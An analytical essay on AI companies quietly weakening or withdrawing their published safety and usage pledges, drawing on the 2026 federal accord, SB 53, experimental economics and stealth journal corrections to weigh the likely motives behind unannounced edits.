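The newest set of federal commitments does nothing about this. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on the safety of advanced models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a news agency report that sets out its terms at length. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

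- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure that problems get fixed

None of these terms requires a company to tell the public when it changes a safety policy, or when it stops following the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, but not to publish what they changed. The 2024 Seoul commitments went further by including a promise of public updates and reasons.

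The accord also has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

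On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines for a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it, quoting Semafor. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

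Auditors might notice a weakened promise, since they will presumably see internal documents. But their job under the accord is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company drops a test from its policy, it no longer intends to run that test, so an auditor could still conclude that the controls are working as intended. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish them.

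### What the rules leave out

No rule described here gives companies a general duty to announce changes to these documents:

- principles pages, such as the one from which Google removed its weapons pledge
- a company's own list of its voluntary commitments, including those made to the White House in 2023 and 2026
- voluntary safety policies that a company keeps apart from its legal framework
- safety frameworks from developers below California's size threshold, unless they have signed the EU code
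- assurances given to reporters, such as OpenAI's in January 2024 that nobody could use its tools to harm people

Usage policies are a partial exception. SB 53 requires developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on a model's use whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must do this too, although only large ones face the penalty. These reports will form a dated record, and anyone who compares them could notice that a ban had been removed. The company doesn't have to point out the removal. It also doesn't have to publish exceptions for particular customers, because those are not generally applicable.

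Extending the duty to justify changes to more documents would close some of these gaps, but it might also lead companies to promise less. A company that writes "we will test fine-tuned versions of every model" has to keep testing them or defend its decision to stop, but if it had written "we will use appropriate testing methods", it could cut the same tests without editing the document. SB 53 allows such vague wording because it requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to each of the ten subjects but mostly doesn't say how demanding that approach must be. Companies can also move their more specific promises into voluntary policies, where they are easier to drop.

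It is too early to tell whether companies are doing this. Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but that policy is voluntary, and the company gave other reasons for the change. A better test would compare, promise by promise, the frameworks companies wrote for the law with the ones they had published before it.

The objection is strongest against the penalty for breaking a framework, because it makes every specific promise a legal risk. The duty to justify a change is a light burden for a company that has a reason it is willing to publish. Legislators could keep that duty and extend it to principles pages without fining companies that fail to follow their principles. Some companies would still choose vaguer wording to avoid the embarrassment of a public retreat, but readers would at least see from the start how little those companies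 had promised.

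## Why an organization might reverse itself silently: evidence from other fields

When no law requires a company to explain an edit, the company can weigh the embarrassment of announcing it against the risk that someone will discover it. Researchers have studied similar choices by politicians, sellers and listed companies. Journal publishers also face this choice when they correct a published paper.

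### The cost of changing a moral position

In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt reported 15 online experiments on leaders who change their minds. According to Medical Xpress' *Mind changing can be risky* (2017), more than 5,500 people in the United States took part. They read about political or business leaders who had dropped a position. Some learned that the leader had first held the position for moral reasons, and others that the leader had held it for practical ones, such as helping the economy.

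In *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, Fradera (2018) describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a side on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, and rated the politician. They then learned that the politician had switched sides and why, and rated the politician again. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, Fritz quotes one version in which a leader supports the death penalty as a matter of justice but later opposes it, also for the sake of justice, because a court can never be certain of guilt.

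Fritz also gives the results for all 15 experiments. They compare leaders who started from moral reasons with leaders who started from practical ones:

| Judgment of the leader who started from moral reasons | Experiments | In the predicted direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Less effective | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 4 | 3 |

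The finding on hypocrisy is the most solid. The finding on effectiveness probably reflects a real but small effect. The evidence looks weak if you count only the significant results, but if there were no effect, 14 or more of 15 experiments would point the predicted way only about once in 2,000 tries. Fradera calls the effect modest and says an analysis of the pooled data supported the main findings.

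The researchers had trouble finding anything that made leaders look less hypocritical. It didn't help if the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, or didn't need popular support. Even participants who agreed with the new position mostly saw the leader as hypocritical. But when leaders attributed the change to a transformative personal experience or to forces outside their control, participants still thought them hypocritical but no longer rated them as less effective or less deserving of support, according to Medical Xpress.

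These results probably apply to companies to some extent. Some scenarios involved business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system, and Fritz notes that chief executives fared no better than politicians. But participants were judging a person, and people may expect less consistency from a company.

A bigger limitation is that every participant knew about the change. The experiments didn't compare a leader who announced a reversal with one who hid it, so they measured the added penalty for reversing a position first put in moral terms. That penalty applies to Google's 2018 list, which appealed to human rights, but not to a rule about how developers register their applications. If companies anticipate this, they would be more open about dropping practical rules than ethical ones. OpenAI's changelog fits that prediction, since it named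 the registration rule and left out the military ban, but two cases are weak evidence.

Fritz doubts that the experimental results apply well to real politicians, because participants saw none of the cues people normally use to judge sincerity, such as a leader's expression, tone of voice and behaviour over time. This objection is weaker for companies, because someone who reads a corporate blog post also gets little more than a few paragraphs of text.

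Fritz also warns that leaders who fear being called hypocrites may keep defending their old position in public while acting on the new one. A company could do the same by leaving a pledge on its website that it no longer keeps. If critics punish every announced reversal as harshly as a broken promise, some companies may decide to leave the page unchanged.

### Reasons that soften the penalty

Political scientists have found that a good explanation can greatly reduce the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public threat. They call this loss "audience costs." Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) tested the effect of an explanation using a fictional president. Fritz reports that the president lost significantly less support after explaining why backing down was in the country's best interest.

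Fritz suggests two reasons why explanations worked in Levendusky and Horowitz's study but did little against the charge of hypocrisy in the experiments by Kreps and colleagues. The first is that backing down from a military threat isn't clearly a moral issue. The second is that Levendusky and Horowitz made it plain to participants that backing down was the right decision. This second reason is more of a problem for companies, because readers of an announcement have only the company's word that the reversal is justified.

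The two sets of experiments suggest that a company withdrawing an ethical pledge will look hypocritical to many people whatever it says, but that it can limit the damage by pointing to new facts or outside pressure. Google did this when it cited global competition, as did Anthropic when it argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace. But giving such a reason draws attention to the reversal.

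A later experiment is closer to the AI cases because it tested not only threats but also promises not to do something, which is what Google's weapons pledge was. For *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues divided 2,226 people into six groups of about 370, and all of them read that one country had invaded another. In some versions the US president threatened to send troops and then didn't. In others the president promised to stay out and then sent them. Some of the presidents who reversed themselves said that new information had changed their minds.

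Presidents lost support both for abandoning a threat and for breaking a promise to stay out, but they lost less for breaking the promise. New information reduced the penalty in both cases, as Levendusky and Horowitz had found. It helped more when the president was abandoning a threat, and participants then rewarded the president for changing course. If this pattern holds for companies, one that drops a promise to abstain from something will face a smaller initial penalty, but explaining the change will also reduce that penalty less.

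That condition is doubtful, because sending troops abroad is very different from changing the terms on which a company sells software. The original result is also in some doubt, because a replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, concludes that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated, or limited to certain periods or contexts.

None of these experiments shows that silence pays. That depends on how likely discovery is, and how much worse it is to be found out than to confess:

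```
Silence costs less when  p × D < A

p = chance that someone finds the edit
D = damage to the company if they do
A = damage from announcing it
```

Suppose a company would lose 10 units of goodwill by announcing a reversal and 25 by being caught hiding it. Silence then loses less goodwill on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If a good explanation cuts the loss from announcing to 5, the chance has to be below 20%. For a page that journalists already watch, the chance may be close to 100%, and Google's change was discovered within hours. The experiments give some idea of the loss from announcing but almost none of the loss from being caught, since none of the leaders in them was caught hiding a change.

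### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out versions of an argument that sellers shouldn't benefit from silence. If buyers know that a seller has information about its product, and the seller could prove it at no cost, they should assume the worst when the seller keeps quiet.

Imagine five restaurants with hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know that every restaurant has a score, and they will pay more for a higher one. A restaurant can post its certificate or leave the window empty, but it can't forge a certificate. If nobody posts one, customers assume that each restaurant has the average score of 3. The restaurant with a 5 can do better by posting its certificate. Once it does, the average among the rest falls to 2.5, which gives the restaurant with a 4 a stronger reason to post too:

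| Restaurants still silent | Score customers assume | Gain to the best of them from posting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the end, only the worst restaurant has an empty window, and everybody knows it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires no law or honesty beyond a ban on forgery, because each restaurant is only trying to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

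The argument can fail in several ways. Posting may cost something. If it costs 0.75, the restaurant with a 2 won't post, since it would gain only 0.5, and an empty window could then mean a 1 or a 2. Customers may also go on assuming that a silent restaurant is average, in which case the restaurants with a 1 and a 2 are both better off hiding their scores. Or a restaurant may not care what these customers think, perhaps because most of its trade comes from somewhere else.

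The most important failure for AI pledges is that customers may not know there is anything to disclose. Everyone in the example knows that a restaurant has a hygiene score. But a usage policy with no change notice looks the same whether the company removed a promise or changed nothing, so hardly anyone knows whether it was edited.

Suppose 100 companies have policy pages, and in one month four announce a change while six silently weaken a promise. A reader who treated the lack of a notice as bad news would suspect 96 companies and be wrong about 90 of them. Readers therefore sensibly ignore ordinary silence, which benefits the six companies. Once a tracker compares the pages and finds the six edits, those companies' silence becomes much more informative, because readers now know that each had something to announce and didn't.

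Even then, the conclusion is weaker than in the restaurant example. The restaurant owner chooses every day to leave the window empty, but whoever wrote the changelog may have left out a line only because they were summarizing.

### Trusting silence too much

Readers could in principle protect themselves by being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious enough. In their experiment, one player had private information and decided whether to reveal it to a second player, who then chose an action.

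The players with information revealed it when it was favourable, roughly as the theory predicts. But the unravelling was incomplete, because they withheld unfavourable information and many of the second players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. How much the first players withheld was closely related to how they thought the second players would react, and on average they were right. Their silence is hard to dismiss as a miscalculation, because they kept quiet when they correctly expected to get away with it.

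Second players were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback, and readers of company policies get very little. A player in a laboratory can learn after each round what the other player was hiding, but a customer who trusts a policy page that looks unchanged may never find out that a promise was removed. News reports and trackers provide some feedback, though mostly to people who already follow the subject. A VoxEU article on these experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

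The second players in the game knew that the other player was withholding something, and many still gave too much benefit of the doubt. Readers of a silently edited page don't know that anything is being withheld, so they are probably easier to mislead. However, the players had only each other to rely on, whereas a single suspicious reader with an old copy of a policy can tell everyone else about the change.

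### Edits that investors missed

Investors have a better reason than most people to compare old and new documents. Listed US companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and much of the text carries over from year to year. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared reports filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier.

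They used four measures of similarity. One, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. In their example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, for a score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two words out of eight with the first sentence, for a score of 0.25. The other three compare how often each word appears, count the steps it takes to turn one text into the other, and measure how much of the text a diff marks as changed.

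Each month the researchers sorted companies into five equal groups by how much their reports had changed, then calculated the returns from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most. With larger companies given more weight, this strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month after the usual adjustments for risk, or up to about 7% a year. The much higher figure in the abstract, over 22% a year, applies only to changes in the section on risk factors. Cohen and colleagues describe their evidence on individual sections as suggestive.

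Share prices barely reacted when companies filed the altered reports. The difference in returns built up over the following months, as the news hinted at in the edits came out, and did not reverse. Changes in wording also predicted weaker earnings and bankruptcies.

One of their examples is Baxter, a maker of medical equipment. In its annual report for 2009, Baxter changed its earlier language about possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also added a passage about closer scrutiny from regulators. The share price didn't move when the report came out on 23 February 2010. In late April, *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported a recall of Baxter's pumps. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around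 those articles.

Judged by the words companies used, 86% of the edits were negative and 14% were positive, and the positive ones predicted higher returns. Legal risk may explain part of the imbalance, since shareholders sue companies more often for leaving out bad news than for leaving out good news.

Comparisons with the previous year's report helped investors notice the edits. About a third of the reports contained phrases such as "compared to last year", and the later returns came mainly from companies whose reports did not. The study also used records of who had downloaded which filings. When a larger share of the people who downloaded a report also downloaded the previous year's, the price reacted sooner and the edits predicted later returns less well.

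Baxter and the other companies put every word in public filings, so *Lazy Prices* is better evidence about partial acknowledgments than about silent edits. It shows that readers can overlook a fully published change for months, even when they have money at stake. A company that wants little attention for a dropped pledge may need only a changelog entry that doesn't mention the old wording. Naming the old pledge alerts readers to the change, as the phrase "compared to last year" does in a filing.

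AI policies should be easier to check than company filings. The average annual report in the sample had over 44,000 words, and most usage policies are a small fraction of that length. But fewer people have a financial reason to read the policies.

The study also gives some support to the idea that edits are early signs of what a company will do. It is weak evidence about any single pledge, though, because the pattern is an average over thousands of filings, and many heavily edited reports must have been followed by nothing unusual. The edits also differ in kind, since companies in the study were often adding warnings about trouble already under way, while a company that deletes a pledge is removing a limit on itself.

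### Unmarked corrections in scientific journals

Scientific publishing has a norm against silent changes. Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* describes how journals that correct a published paper normally add a notice explaining what has changed and why. A policy reversal counts as announced if it meets almost exactly the same standard.

René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, found that a journal had altered a paper without any such notice. Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024) reports that he complained on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and told the publisher, Elsevier. The journal issued a formal correction that July. Aquarius said he was upset because a reader can't be properly critical without knowing "what has happened".

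He and four colleagues then looked for more cases. Their 2024 paper, *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, which a journal published in 2025, defines a stealth correction as one or more changes to a published article without a correction note or any other sign that the text has changed. According to Radboud University, they documented 131 stealth corrections across various publishers and fields.

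Nobody knows how common stealth corrections are. Aquarius told Radboudumc, his own institution, that the secrecy of the practice makes it extremely difficult to study comprehensively. The cases he and his colleagues found are those that somebody happened to notice, and the same is true of the known silent edits by AI companies. In a February 2026 update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues said they had added new cases to their database and written a guide to reporting them.

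Their definition of a stealth correction is broader than that of a silent edit because it includes improvements. Aquarius thinks journals should disclose every correction, even of a misplaced comma, with its date and reason. On this view an unmarked change is a fault in itself, so critics don't have to show that the new text is worse or that the publisher meant to deceive anyone.

Part of the case for that rule carries over to AI companies. Scientists cite papers and build on them, so they need to know which version they relied on. Researchers who score companies on their published commitments have the same need, as do customers who choose a supplier partly for its policies. But a paper reports completed work, and a journal shouldn't change what an experiment found. A pledge concerns what a company will do in future, and the company can have good reasons to change its plans. The scientific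 norm therefore supports a duty to mark changes to a pledge, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have kept the pledge.

The norm also hasn't been enough to prevent silent changes. Publishers made those 131 changes in a field that already had a standard form of notice and plenty of expert readers. Aquarius and his colleagues want publishers to log every change publicly. An AI company that did the same would publish a complete version history, including the edits that whoever writes the changelog considers too minor to list.

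## What the cases reveal about motive

The main cases run from no acknowledgment at all to a full one:

| Promise withdrawn | Who brought it to light | Parts of an acknowledgment given at the time | Unprompted? | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: White House commitments, taken off its website (March 2025) | The Midas Project | None | No | Said it still followed them; put the list back by August 2025 |
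| OpenAI: ban on military use (January 2024) | The Intercept | Change, vague reason | Only the vague notice | Signed Pentagon contracts from June 2025 |
| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models (April 2025) | Steven Adler | Change, general reasons | Yes | Kept the weaker wording |
| Google: weapons and surveillance pledge (February 2025) | Reporters | Change, reasons | Yes | Signed a classified Pentagon deal in April 2026 |
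| Anthropic: defining ASL-4 in advance (March 2025) | Anthropic's changelog, then Garrison Lovely | All three, but not in the web summary | Yes | Never finished the definition |
| Anthropic: protecting models from most insiders (May 2025) | Anthropic | All three | Yes | Released Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| OpenAI: tracking persuasion risks (April 2025) | OpenAI | All three | Yes | Handled persuasion under other policies |
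| Anthropic: pausing if safeguards fell behind (February 2026) | Anthropic | All three, across two documents | Yes | Published redlines of later revisions |

In these cases, a company's openness about a change is a poor guide to how much it gave up. Anthropic acknowledged nothing when it took down the list of White House commitments, but it probably hadn't withdrawn any of them. It was far more open about dropping its pause commitment, the central promise of its safety policy.

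### Concealment and sincerity

Critics of these edits often claim both that the company hoped nobody would notice and that its stated reasons aren't the real ones, but either claim can be true without the other.

Silence is some evidence that a company wanted to avoid notice, because a company that wants people to know about a change will describe it. It is much weaker evidence of why the company made the change. Google's executives might have kept the word "weapons" out of their post to avoid another staff revolt like the one over Project Maven. They would have had that reason whether they had sincerely come to believe that democracies needed the company's help with defence or only wanted the contracts. The omission is about equally likely in either case, so it does little to show which motive they had.

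Announcing a change doesn't prove good motives either. Anthropic openly narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet the standard. OpenAI told readers it would put less effort into safety drills. Both changes made the companies' work easier, though both companies may have believed their explanations. A company can openly announce a self-serving change if it expects its reasons to persuade people.

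A useful check on a company's stated reason is whether it explains the whole change. OpenAI's work with DARPA better explains an exception to its military ban than the removal of the entire ban, and Google's argument about global competition barely explains the change on surveillance. Both reasons may be sincere but incomplete.

Silence does affect this check, because a company that explains an edit only after someone finds it, as OpenAI did with DARPA, has had time to pick the most attractive reason.

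### How much an omission counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here the evidence is that a company left the withdrawn promise out of its notice, and the two explanations are that it hoped to avoid notice and that it didn't mind:

```
likelihood ratio = chance of the omission if the company hoped to avoid notice
                   ÷ chance of the omission if it didn't mind

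odds afterwards  = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies each weaken a promise. Twenty hope nobody will see the change, and 18 of those (90%) leave the promise out of their notice. The other 80 don't mind if people see it, but 24 of them (30%) leave it out anyway, through haste or habit. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Of the 42 companies that left the promise out, 18 (43%) hoped nobody would see the change. The omission should therefore roughly double a reader's suspicion, from 20% to 43%, but the innocent explanation is still more likely.

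The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same ratio of 3, someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%, and someone who starts at 5% ends at 14%. Two people can agree on how strong the evidence from an omission is and still disagree about the company because they trusted it to different degrees beforehand.

The ratio also depends on the company's habits and on the promise:

| Situation | Omits it if hoping to avoid notice | Omits it if it doesn't mind | Likelihood ratio | Chance it hoped to avoid notice |
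|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Company often edits pages without notice | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Famous promise | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Famous promise, and the company expects reporters to catch it | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |

If a company often edits its pages without saying what it removed, readers can infer almost nothing about its motive from one more omission. In a harmless example from July 2026, Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub that it had updated its Responsible Scaling Policy that February "to reflect our current understanding of AI", without mentioning that it had dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic can't have been hoping to hide the change, because its chief scientist had discussed it with TIME. People who write short summaries evidently leave out dropped promises even when the company has already publicised the change.

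That makes OpenAI's one-line changelog entry of January 2024 less suspicious than it looks on its own. But in 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register, it named the rule it was dropping, so its habits don't fully excuse the 2024 entry.

The writer of a policy notice is unlikely to forget a famous promise, so leaving it out is less likely to be an innocent mistake. But the withdrawal of a famous promise is also nearly impossible to hide, so a company that would like to hide it may announce it instead. Google's 2018 list was famous, and the executives who replaced it must have expected reporters to notice. It is more plausible that they wanted to limit the attention, by publishing nothing about weapons that journalists could quote, than that they expected nobody to find out.

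The company's answer when somebody asks is a further piece of evidence. Take the 42 companies in the starting example that left the promise out:

| Answer when asked | Of the 18 hoping to avoid notice | Of the 24 that don't mind | Likelihood ratio | Chance it hoped to avoid notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the change fully | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 23% |
| Avoids the question | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 65% |
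| Falsely denies that anything changed | 20% | 5% | 4 | 75% |

A full explanation lowers the suspicion to about where it began, while an evasive answer raises it well above half. Google's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance, so that response belongs in the middle row. OpenAI's answers are harder to place because its spokesperson was evasive at first, but an executive explained the change within days.

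A denial counts against a company only if it is false. An accurate denial should lower suspicion about as much as a full explanation, and Jack Clark's denial about the White House list seems to have been accurate.

These tables can also mislead readers who treat related clues as independent. If someone at Google had decided that nobody should discuss the old list, that decision would explain both the thin blog post and the spokesperson's refusal. Multiplying a ratio for each would then count the same fact twice.

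### Other reasons for an incomplete notice

A silent deletion may be routine maintenance, since web editors often move or merge text without thinking about what it commits the company to. If so, we would expect the deletion to come with a redesign, unrelated text to disappear too, and the company to repair the page once someone complains. Anthropic's removal of the White House list fits this explanation fairly well. People of Color in Tech reported that the page had previously been called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", so the company was renaming it as well as reorganising it.

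Maintenance is a poor explanation for OpenAI's military edit. The old policy listed weapons development and military use side by side, and OpenAI kept the first and dropped the second, so somebody must have decided to remove it. The silence about the removal may not have been deliberate. The Intercept noted that the rewrite included many other substantial changes in language and formatting, which makes a careless summary more believable. But a large rewrite also makes a deletion easier to hide, so its size doesn't favour either explanation.

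Lawyers may tell a company to say little about an old promise, because a detailed statement could help someone who sues over it. None of the three companies appears to have given this as its reason. A company following such advice should stay quiet even after reporters find the edit, since the legal risk remains. A company that only hoped to avoid notice has less to gain from silence once the story is out. OpenAI's explanations in January 2024 are therefore evidence against this motive. Google's refusal to answer questions is consistent with legal caution, but also with a press office that simply wanted the story to end.

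A company may conceal a withdrawal out of legal caution, for example if its lawyer advises keeping the withdrawal quiet and it agrees. Internal emails would be better evidence of the company's motive than anything on a web page.

Some cases may reflect poor coordination between the people who write a policy, the people who edit the website and the people who answer reporters. If so, the company's statements should be inconsistent, with a full account in one document and a poor one in another. This is the best explanation for Anthropic's reply to Lovely about ASL-4, since a spokesperson who knew about the changelog entry would surely have cited it.

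Google's statements were much more consistent because its press office only repeated the blog post. There is little sign of confusion, though the consistency doesn't prove a deliberate strategy.

Whoever wrote the notice may have thought that the new text meant the same as the old. OpenAI came close to saying this when it described the old policy as unclear about its DARPA work. But Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer specialising in the safety of autonomous systems, saw a clear difference between the two policies. Khlaaf told The Intercept that OpenAI was well aware of the dangers of military use, and cited a 2022 paper that Khlaaf had written with OpenAI researchers. This doesn't show what whoever wrote the changelog entry believed, since someone writing a notice at a large company often doesn't know everything that others there know.

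A simple way to test such a belief is to ask the company to restore the old wording. If nothing has changed, the company should lose little by doing so. Anthropic restored its White House list. Demis Hassabis told Time that nothing had changed about Google's principles, but Google hasn't restored the four exclusions. A company might still refuse for an innocent reason, such as the old wording being confusing, but it could then write a clearer version of the same limit. Neither Google nor OpenAI did so at the time.

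A careless summary is probably the best explanation for OpenAI's omission of the fine-tuning change in April 2025, since the same list disclosed other, unflattering changes. For the military ban, carelessness and a wish to avoid attention both remain plausible. A wish to limit attention is more likely in Google's case, because the list it removed was so well known and the company wouldn't discuss the change when asked.

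### The edits nobody catches

All of this evidence comes from edits that somebody found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies withdraw 100 promises in a year, announcing 40 and silently editing the other 60. If outsiders catch only 15 of the silent edits, anyone counting the known cases would find 55 withdrawals and conclude that 27% were silent, when the true figure is 60%. Better tracking would raise the apparent share of silent edits even if companies behaved no worse.

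The edits that people catch are also not typical. All eight cases in the opening table involve OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although dozens of companies publish policies for their models. Reporters and campaigners watch these three closely, so the table is weak evidence of which companies make the most silent edits. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, even OpenAI's military edit went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later. A small developer could probably have made the same change without anyone writing about it.

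The known cases are a poor sample for studying motive. A company that was good at hiding withdrawals would remove obscure promises from pages that nobody archives, and those edits wouldn't be recorded. Known silent edits may therefore involve more carelessness and less skilful concealment than silent edits in general.

Announced reversals have a selection problem too, because a company may announce a change only when it cannot hide it. Even a secretive company would probably have announced the end of a promise as well known as Anthropic's pause commitment, so that announcement is weak evidence of candour.

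Suppose a candid company announces 95% of its withdrawals, while a secretive one announces 80% of those involving famous promises and 10% of those involving obscure ones. The candid company is then only about 1.2 times as likely as the secretive one to announce the end of a famous promise, but 9.5 times as likely to announce the end of an obscure one. Companies therefore deserve more credit for admitting to changes that outsiders might never have found. OpenAI's line about safety drills and Anthropic's account of its insider exception are better evidence of openness than Anthropic's long post about the end of its pause commitment. They don't show that either company is candid about everything, since both companies' lists of changes have gaps.

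The problem gets worse when companies make promises in private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed in August to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models. The framework is unpublished, at least for now, so archives can't save a copy, and outsiders would learn that it had been weakened only if an official or an employee told them. If more commitments move into agreements like this one, the number of known silent edits could fall without companies becoming any more open. The government would have its own copy and could object to changes, but it might have reasons not to publicise them.

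### What the AI Safety Index measures

The broadest recent survey of broken and weakened promises is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts used it to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came too close to a danger threshold. The institute also reported that, between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies reversed their bans on military use.

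Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions to their pause pledges, while one reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments and that Meta had also backslid. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges entirely. She also said that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same, but this leaves out Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay its most powerful models if it has a significant lead.

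The finding on military bans is less precise. Google's 2018 pledge covered weapons, not military work in general. Meta kept its ban on military uses of its Llama models but made an exception in November 2024 for US agencies, their contractors and four close allies, and announced a wider exception in September 2025. The institute's history of Anthropic's defence work starts with a partnership in November 2024 and gives no date for an earlier ban or its removal. All four companies moved towards military work, but "reversed a ban" fits OpenAI's edit much better than Anthropic's record.

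The Index measures how far companies have retreated, but none of its 37 indicators covers whether a company announced a change, named the old promise or gave a reason. The institute notes that OpenAI removed its military ban "quietly" but does not score this separately. The closest indicator covers system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts. It tracks whether companies publish version histories and the reasoning behind the prompts, and an indicator for safety promises could track the same things.

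As a result, the count of four companies includes quite different levels of openness. Anthropic explained its change at length, while OpenAI's changelog presented its new provision about rivals as a clarification. The Index doesn't record how Google DeepMind or Meta presented their changes. The total is therefore almost no help in judging whether silent edits were becoming more common.

The grades could even favour a company that hides a retreat, because graders can penalise only what they know about. The institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Anthropic's openly announced change drew one of the harshest comments in the Index, from a reviewer who thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+.

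Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which depend on the experts' judgment, than for the claim that companies weakened their pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

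The Index also helps in judging the reasons companies gave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that people at these companies "feel really trapped in this race" and fear that competitors will overtake them if they stop. Competitive pressure could explain why four rivals loosened similar promises within a few years, but the shared pattern doesn't show that their explanations were sincere, because all four might have wanted more revenue and found competition a convenient excuse.

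Their positions on regulation are a better test. A company that gave up a promise only because its rivals wouldn't make the same one should welcome a law that binds them all. The institute found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed support for a coordinated slowdown or pause, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. Those conditions fit the argument about rivals, but while they remain out of reach, a company can support a pause without having to slow down. Support for a specific law that would slow both the company and its competitors would be much more convincing.
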